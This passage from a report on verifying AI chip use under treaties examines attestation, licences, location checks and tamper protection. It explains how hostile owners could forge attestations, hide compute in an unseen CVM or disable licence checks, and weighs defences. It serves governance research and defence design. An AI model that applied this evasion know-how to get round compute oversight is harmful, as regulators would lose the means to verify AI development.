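The check can also fail if someone takes over a landmark server and falsifies its timings, or if the chip is in a warehouse and can't reply. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the check would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. They also report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s.

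### A workload report from the host's CVM

Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations in a training run. A program in the CVM counts the operations and reports the total, and the server's processor attests that the program is the approved one. The GPU's own signature covers its firmware and settings but not this total.

This mechanism relies on the component that the attacks broke. Gu and colleagues write that Nvidia's threat model for confidential GPUs inherits the assumptions of TDX and AMD's SEV. A regulator who accepts the report also relies on those assumptions, including that whoever houses the server won't attack its memory bus. The owner can cheat without touching the GPU. With a stolen Intel key, the owner can forge the report without running the counting program. With a false measurement, as in DDRop, the owner can run an altered program that attests as the approved one.

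Fixing the memory encryption would not be enough. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second CVM, which the first can't see, and do undeclared work there. The declarations as a whole would then be false even if every report were true. She considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The 100 hidden GPUs would perform 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. She cites 10^24 as the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

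Much of this remains hypothetical. Ansari rates TEE-based workload reports as needing research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI chips. One of his reasons is out of date. He says that confidential computing on GPUs does not support several GPUs at once, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes systems that do. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI services it studied, from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered Nvidia's confidential computing through its API, so a regulator could not simply connect to these services and start checking.

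### An operating licence

The chip checks the regulator's signature on an operating licence using only the regulator's public key, which isn't secret. Stealing the chip's attestation key therefore doesn't let the owner forge a licence. To get around the requirement, the owner has to disable the check or trick the regulator into issuing a genuine licence.

A licence that the regulator renews after a GPU-signed location check is as reliable as that check. A licence that depends on a workload report from the CVM is much weaker, because an owner who can falsify the report can trick the regulator into renewing the licence each time.

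The owner has to attack the GPU itself to disable the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes the fastest kind of off-switch to deploy as one in firmware that uses security hardware chips already have. But according to the paper, a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure. With the scattered security blocks that Ansari describes, each block would control a piece of essential logic, so disabling one would gain the owner little.

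Ansari doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against glitches and side channels. Glitches seem the greater danger, because a block that only verifies the regulator's signature has no signing key for a side channel to leak. The chip also has to store its remaining allowance where the owner can't restore an older value. Ordinary server memory would be a poor choice, because the processor wouldn't detect that the value had been replaced with an older one.

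A licence also has to tolerate occasional failures by honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If a single failure locked a chip permanently, the probability of locking an honest chip within 1,000 checks would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. When they applied this rule to their simulated timings, it locked 11 of 20 honest chips. They therefore propose short leases that lapse after a failed check and resume after the next success. They also flag a chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks.

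A smuggler who falsifies a chip's reports has to keep convincing the regulator, whereas one who disables its licence check needs no further contact with anyone. Successfully disabling the check would therefore be harder to detect and more useful to the smuggler.

### The dispute over TEEs in AI governance

Gloria Z argues for TEE-based monitoring in a post she wrote as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme. The post doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. In private AI services already on the market, a user's app checks the attestation of the server's TEE. An auditor could make the same check and require the attested software to log its computing use and screen requests for misuse, without reading anyone's chats. She argues that companies would pay for much of this infrastructure themselves because customers want privacy.

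She accepts that stealing keys through the memory bus is "relatively low-hanging fruit in an international treaty scenario", but thinks the security flaws of TEEs, though numerous, can be fixed. She finds it harder to see how an auditor could account for all the computing in a data centre, or why rival states should trust the few companies that put keys into chips. She prefers to address much of this by using hardware with open designs.

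She is right that the flaws are fixable in principle, since client SGX had the freshness checks that servers lack. Her commercial argument is weaker, because Intel dropped those checks to serve cloud customers who wanted more memory, and she concedes that a company gains little by hardening a product against extreme adversaries. Commercial demand will probably produce better software auditing, but a government that wants a more secure memory bus may have to require it or pay for it.

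*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic, describing TEE-based governance as viable now for smaller models but not yet for the largest. Part of its evidence is a test of a DeepSeek model under Intel TDX, but that test measured performance, not resistance to a hostile owner. A model that runs entirely on a server's processor also depends completely on the component the interposers attack.

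Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, is more sceptical. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues as saying that detailed workload verification with TEEs is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although they think the technology is getting closer to allowing it. They consider it highly feasible for cloud companies to collect data on computing use and cut off customers who break the rules. In another paper, Sastry, Heim and colleagues call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Both papers predate the interposer attacks, so the doubts in them rest on the immaturity of the technology, and the attacks add a separate reason for doubt.

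The two camps also assume different adversaries. Heim's preferred measures work when an honest cloud company stands between the regulator and the developer, which makes physical attacks a minor concern. Those measures don't cover chips in a developer's own building, as Ansari notes, or a state that controls its clouds. Gloria Z wants to verify a treaty with such a state. That is when a regulator most needs accurate reports from chips, but also when it has the least reason to trust the chips now available.

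## Defences for hardware in an opponent's hands

Better defences could change how the processor encrypts memory, what software it runs, which machines a verifier accepts, or how chips and servers are built. Most published proposals are designed for cloud customers, who can often trust the company that guards the building. A defence that works well for them may therefore be useless to a government that suspects that company.

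### Encryption that varies on every write

The most thorough repair would give server processors two protections that client SGX had, a new ciphertext on every write and a freshness check. New ciphertexts would make TEE.fail's dictionary useless, but DDRop could still leave old data in place undetected unless the processor also checked freshness. A freshness check alone would not stop an observer from matching repeated ciphertexts.

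The two also depend on each other. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes counter mode, in which the encryption engine turns a line's address and a write counter into a pad, a string of random-looking bits, and combines the pad with the data:

C = P ⊕ E(A, v)

The engine encrypts data by XORing it with a pad, which it makes by encrypting the address and a counter with AES under a secret key. It must never use the same pad twice. Suppose the pad is 1011 and the data is 0110, so the ciphertext is 1101. An attacker then restores the old counter in memory, and the processor encrypts new data, 0011, with the same pad, which gives 1000. When the attacker XORs the two ciphertexts, the pad cancels out and leaves 0101, the XOR of the two pieces of data. Anyone who can guess one piece can calculate the other. The counters therefore need an integrity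 tree, which Intel removed for servers.

Intel has said that microcode can't change its encryption engine. AMD's design shows why other vendors probably face the same limit. According to Asad and colleagues, its AES circuits sit in the memory controllers, whereas microcode changes how the processor cores carry out instructions. An update would also need room for about 17 billion counters in a terabyte of memory, and the controller would have to fetch and check counters on every access. The Battering RAM researchers likewise concluded that a defence would require redesigning memory encryption itself, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

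Such a redesign would take a seventh more memory, and the tree would also slow programs down by an amount that is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on how they use memory. The overhead may be lower for AI models than for databases. A model's weights stay the same while it answers queries, so one counter could in principle cover gigabytes of them.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised such a redesign in its response to the attacks. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

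A redesigned engine would remove the known cheap ways for a cloud provider's technician to read a customer's memory or forge a measurement, though addresses would stay visible. A hostile owner trying to deceive a verifier would have to attack the chip itself. That would be a big improvement, since De Meulemeester and colleagues have published DDRop's schematics and firmware, and an owner can now order the parts. But the redesign would help only with processors made after the change. Older ones would still have genuine certificates, so the verifier would have to refuse them all.

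### What software can do in the meantime

Masking secrets with random numbers before writing them to memory can protect a cloud customer's signing key from an attacker who only observes the memory bus. If Intel also masked the secrets in its signing enclaves, it would be much harder to repeat the TEE.fail attack that extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).

Masking doesn't help against replay. If an attacker drops the writes of both a masked value and its mask, the old pair stays in memory and still combines into a valid old value. Masking also can't protect a measurement that the TDX module holds, because the customer doesn't write that module's code. A hostile owner with a DDRop device could therefore still produce false attestations, however carefully everyone else masked their programs.

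### Tying a machine to a guarded site

If the hardware can't resist a physical attack, a verifier can try to accept only machines that attackers can't reach. The simplest method is to reject any quote whose processor identifier isn't on an allow-list. Chuang and colleagues describe this as stricter than checking that a machine is in some reputable cloud, and report that several blockchain deployments are adopting one or both measures.

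An allow-list is reliable only if someone has found out where each processor is and made sure that nobody extracted its keys earlier, for example before selling the server second-hand. Intel offers a partial remedy for used machines. A factory reset of SGX gives the machine a new platform identifier, and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, endorsements of the old identifier then stop working.

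Other schemes let an organisation vouch for its machines with a signature, so that each verifier doesn't have to keep a list.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What ties the machine to the claim | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Whoever keeps the list | Processor identifier | In use |
| AMD's key for cloud providers | AMD, for a registered provider | A separate signing key | Available for SEV-SNP |
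| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Platform identifier | Available for SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that runs the machine | Processor identifier | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | A second security chip | Prototype on TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations | Identifier in a shared registry | Human witnesses only |

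With **TEE Anchor**, an organisation signs certificates for its processors' identifiers, and a verifier checks the identifier in an attestation against the certified ones. An administrator takes each identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker. Sakurai chose to certify the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

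Sakurai's evaluation measured only running time. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on both TDX and SGX, and registering a machine took about 6 or 7. The Arm part ran on an emulator because no production hardware was available. The scheme adds little running time, as expected for a signature and a comparison. Its security depends on attackers being unable to physically reach the organisation's machines, which no software test could check. Sakurai puts badly run sites and tampering before delivery outside the threat model.

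**Data Center Execution Assurance** (DCEA) brings in a second witness on the server's own circuit board. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts and signs them on request. The check works as follows:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM's main key, which vouches for the physical security of the machine.
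2. As the machine starts, the TPM, or a virtual version of it, records hashes of the firmware and operating system.
3. The CVM produces a TDX quote with measurements of much the same software, and the quote also vouches for the TPM's signing key.
4. The verifier checks one signature chain up to Intel and the other up to the cloud provider, and confirms that the measurements agree.

The comparison is meant to stop an operator from pairing a TDX quote from one machine with a TPM statement from another. If the customer rents a whole physical server, another Intel feature measures the hypervisor. The scheme doesn't yet work on AMD's machines, because SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine only at launch and has no registers for recording what the VM loads later.

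Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA on TDX servers in Google's cloud. They proved, in a formal model, that it behaves like an ideal TEE that knows its location, even if the host's software is malicious. The proof doesn't cover a malicious host company, since they treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack.

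Sakurai objects that DCEA is slow, citing 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. This delay hardly matters for a check made once per connection. Sakurai's other objection, that TPMs have flaws of their own, is more serious, since TPM-Fail, an attack published in 2020, recovered keys from TPMs without physical access. But DCEA can also check the software outside the CVM, which TEE Anchor does not do. With either scheme, if someone carries a server out of the building, its certificates remain valid until the organisation revokes them.

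**The Proof of Cloud project**, which shares its name with the DCEA paper, doesn't need the operator's signature. Its members keep a registry that links processor identifiers to locations, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written in the first half of 2026, found that only the first of three planned levels was in operation. The first level relies on human witnesses, the second would add DCEA, and the third would add continuous monitoring. Nobody could search the registry at the time, and the survey's author doubts that witnessing processors one by one can scale.

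Any of these schemes protects a cloud customer by stopping an attacker with a stolen key from posing as a machine in a guarded data centre, which is how the relay attack against Nvidia's attestation began. The customer still depends on the cloud company and the courts with authority over it. In 2023, according to the survey, the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Spreading work over several countries helps the customer get correct results, since a single honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but it makes secrecy harder to protect, because the data can leak from any operator that holds it.

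Guarding the site also doesn't stop software-only breaks such as Mior, which became public in November 2026. Mior diverts the AMD Secure Processor's start-up writes to a graphics card. As a result, part of the table that records who owns each page of memory stays empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could then switch on debugging in a CVM, which worked in all 1,000 attempts, and give a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although it needs control of the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. AI servers already contain suitable cards. Unlike the interposer attacks, Mior has a fix, and AMD planned to send server makers the last part in December.

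### Location and attestation depend on each other

Suppose a government wants to know whether a chip is still in Malaysia and asks it for a signed reply. The reply is believable only if nobody has extracted the chip's key. Under the schemes above, the verifier would believe this because the chip is in a guarded building, but the government doesn't know which building the chip is in. Chip governance proposals that use attestation to establish location therefore can't rely on these confidential computing defences alone, because the verifier would already need to know where the chip is to trust its reply.

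The schemes avoid the circularity by trusting an organisation. Sakurai acknowledges that the claim of affiliation depends on trust in that organisation's physical security, and a bank that rents from a large cloud company can reasonably extend that trust. In chip governance, however, the organisation may itself be the suspect, and if a smuggler signs certificates for its own servers, they prove only that the smuggler runs those servers. Certificates also identify who manages a machine, but not where it is. Sakurai expects organisations to revoke certificates for machines they sell, but a reseller diverting chips to a forbidden country would have an incentive not to.

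Timing the replies provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because signals can't travel faster than light. But it only limits how far away the key can be, so the verifier must still assume that the key has stayed in the chip. This assumption is better supported for an H100 than for a server processor, so a location check signed by the GPU is less circular than one that relies on Intel's or AMD's attestation.

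A verifier can avoid circular reasoning by relying on someone who has seen the machine and doesn't work for its owner. Proof of Cloud uses such witnesses on a small scale. A treaty inspectorate could do something similar by checking each server at installation, sealing it, and signing a certificate for its identifier. TEE Anchor's format would suit this because any organisation can issue and revoke the certificates, but someone would first have to extend it to GPUs. Between visits, a verifier could trust the certificate only as far as it trusted the seal.

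### Seals, enclosures and inspections

Physical protection comes in three forms. Tamper resistance, such as a strong enclosure, makes a device hard to interfere with. Tamper evidence, such as a seal, reveals interference afterwards. Tamper response erases the device's secrets when its sensors detect an intrusion. Many hardware security modules protect their keys this way.

Seals on a provider's servers are of little use to a cloud customer, who never visits to inspect them. A responding enclosure would help more, because opening the server would erase its keys, and an honest provider could restart the work elsewhere. But the enclosure would be inconvenient, because failed memory modules have to be replaced, and power, network cables and coolant all have to pass through its walls.

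A hostile owner can practise on spare units until they find a way past the sensors or learn to copy the seal. The verifier's advantage is that it can choose which servers to open. Suppose the owner has tampered with a fraction f of them, and the inspectors open n at random and recognise tampering with probability p. The chance that they find at least one case is about:

1 − (1 − fp)^n

If the owner has tampered with 5% of the servers and the seals reveal all tampering, inspectors who open 59 servers have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. If the seals reveal only half of all tampering, inspectors need to open 119 for the same chance. If the owner has altered only one of 1,250 servers, opening 59 gives a less than 5% chance of finding it.

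Inspections therefore work best alongside a registry that makes the owner steal a separate key for every server they want to lie about. If a scheme accepts any genuine machine, the owner needs to open only one server, which can be outside the inspected site.

Inspectors also have to know what to look for. DDRop's interposer must be in place whenever the owner forges a measurement, so an inspector who pulls out the memory modules without warning could find it. With TEE.fail, the owner can remove the equipment long before inspectors arrive, and the stolen key keeps working. Only evidence that someone had opened the server would reveal that attack. The Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits might take place on dates the owner knows in advance. Such audits would miss a removable interposer but could still find a broken seal.

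### Tamper protection inside the chip

Building the sensors into the chip would avoid some of the trouble with enclosures. AMD announced such a product on 12 November 2026, but for its Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not its EPYC server processors. According to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026), the new devices have a second piece of silicon with sensors, bonded over the entire back of the main one. Attackers with laboratory equipment often reach the transistors from the back because layers of wiring cover the front. If someone removes or tampers with the protective silicon, the chip does not start.

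AMD is aiming its Versal TR devices at defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking. PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026) says samples are due in 2027 and production in 2028, so independent researchers will have to wait to test attacks on them.

The same layer on an EPYC processor would not have stopped any of the interposer attacks, because they never touched the processor. It would be more useful on a GPU with memory inside the package, where an attacker has to reach the silicon to get the identity key. A cloud customer would gain little from it, because a technician is unlikely to take a rented GPU apart. It could matter a great deal to a verifier facing a hostile owner, because it is meant to stop the one attack that would defeat a GPU-signed location check. AMD's product suggests that a large chip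 maker can build such a layer on a complex chip, but it is not yet evidence that the layer would withstand an attack by a determined state.

Rival states would also have to trust the company that made the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes research on open hardware meant to reduce that need. One project would derive a signing key from tiny random differences in the silicon each time the chip needs it, so no copy is stored and probing tends to destroy the differences. Another would let outsiders inspect a finished chip without damaging it. The signing-key project is a four-year programme, and a complete open TEE is still years away, according to the survey.

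### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie works out the design with thousands of security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block performs a minor but essential task, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and a signed licence tops it up. To get a licence, the owner sends a random number generated by the block to the licensing authority, which returns a licence for that number. A stolen chip would therefore stop by itself, even in a shielded room that no signal could reach.

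Petrie's design largely reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Here the attacker must disable every block on the chip. If an attacker can disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and the chip has 10,000 blocks, the chance of disabling them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip. Petrie adds that AI chips have features too fine for most common circuit-editing tools, and that blocks could check licences at random moments so that a single power glitch wouldn't trick them all at once.

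This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A design flaw would be in every copy, so one attack might defeat all 10,000 blocks. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one without any cryptography. In that design, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret random bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block picks. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who had recorded every licence would still have to guess about 25 bits of a new one, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second.

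Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip, however varied the blocks were. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently stop all the chips. Petrie proposes splitting the authority among several parties and keeping backups in different places.

The blocks wouldn't benefit cloud customers, and they would add a new way for the service to fail. For a verifier, the design has a great advantage because it doesn't rely on a report from the chip. The authority could grant licences based on inspections, so an owner who had forged every attestation would still need a fresh licence. But the main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a secret billion-dollar project outside government that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He describes resisting a state that attacks its chips openly as the more ambitious goal, and verifiers would need that resistance if a government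 abandoned a treaty. Petrie didn't build a prototype, so his defences against glitches and circuit editing are untested.
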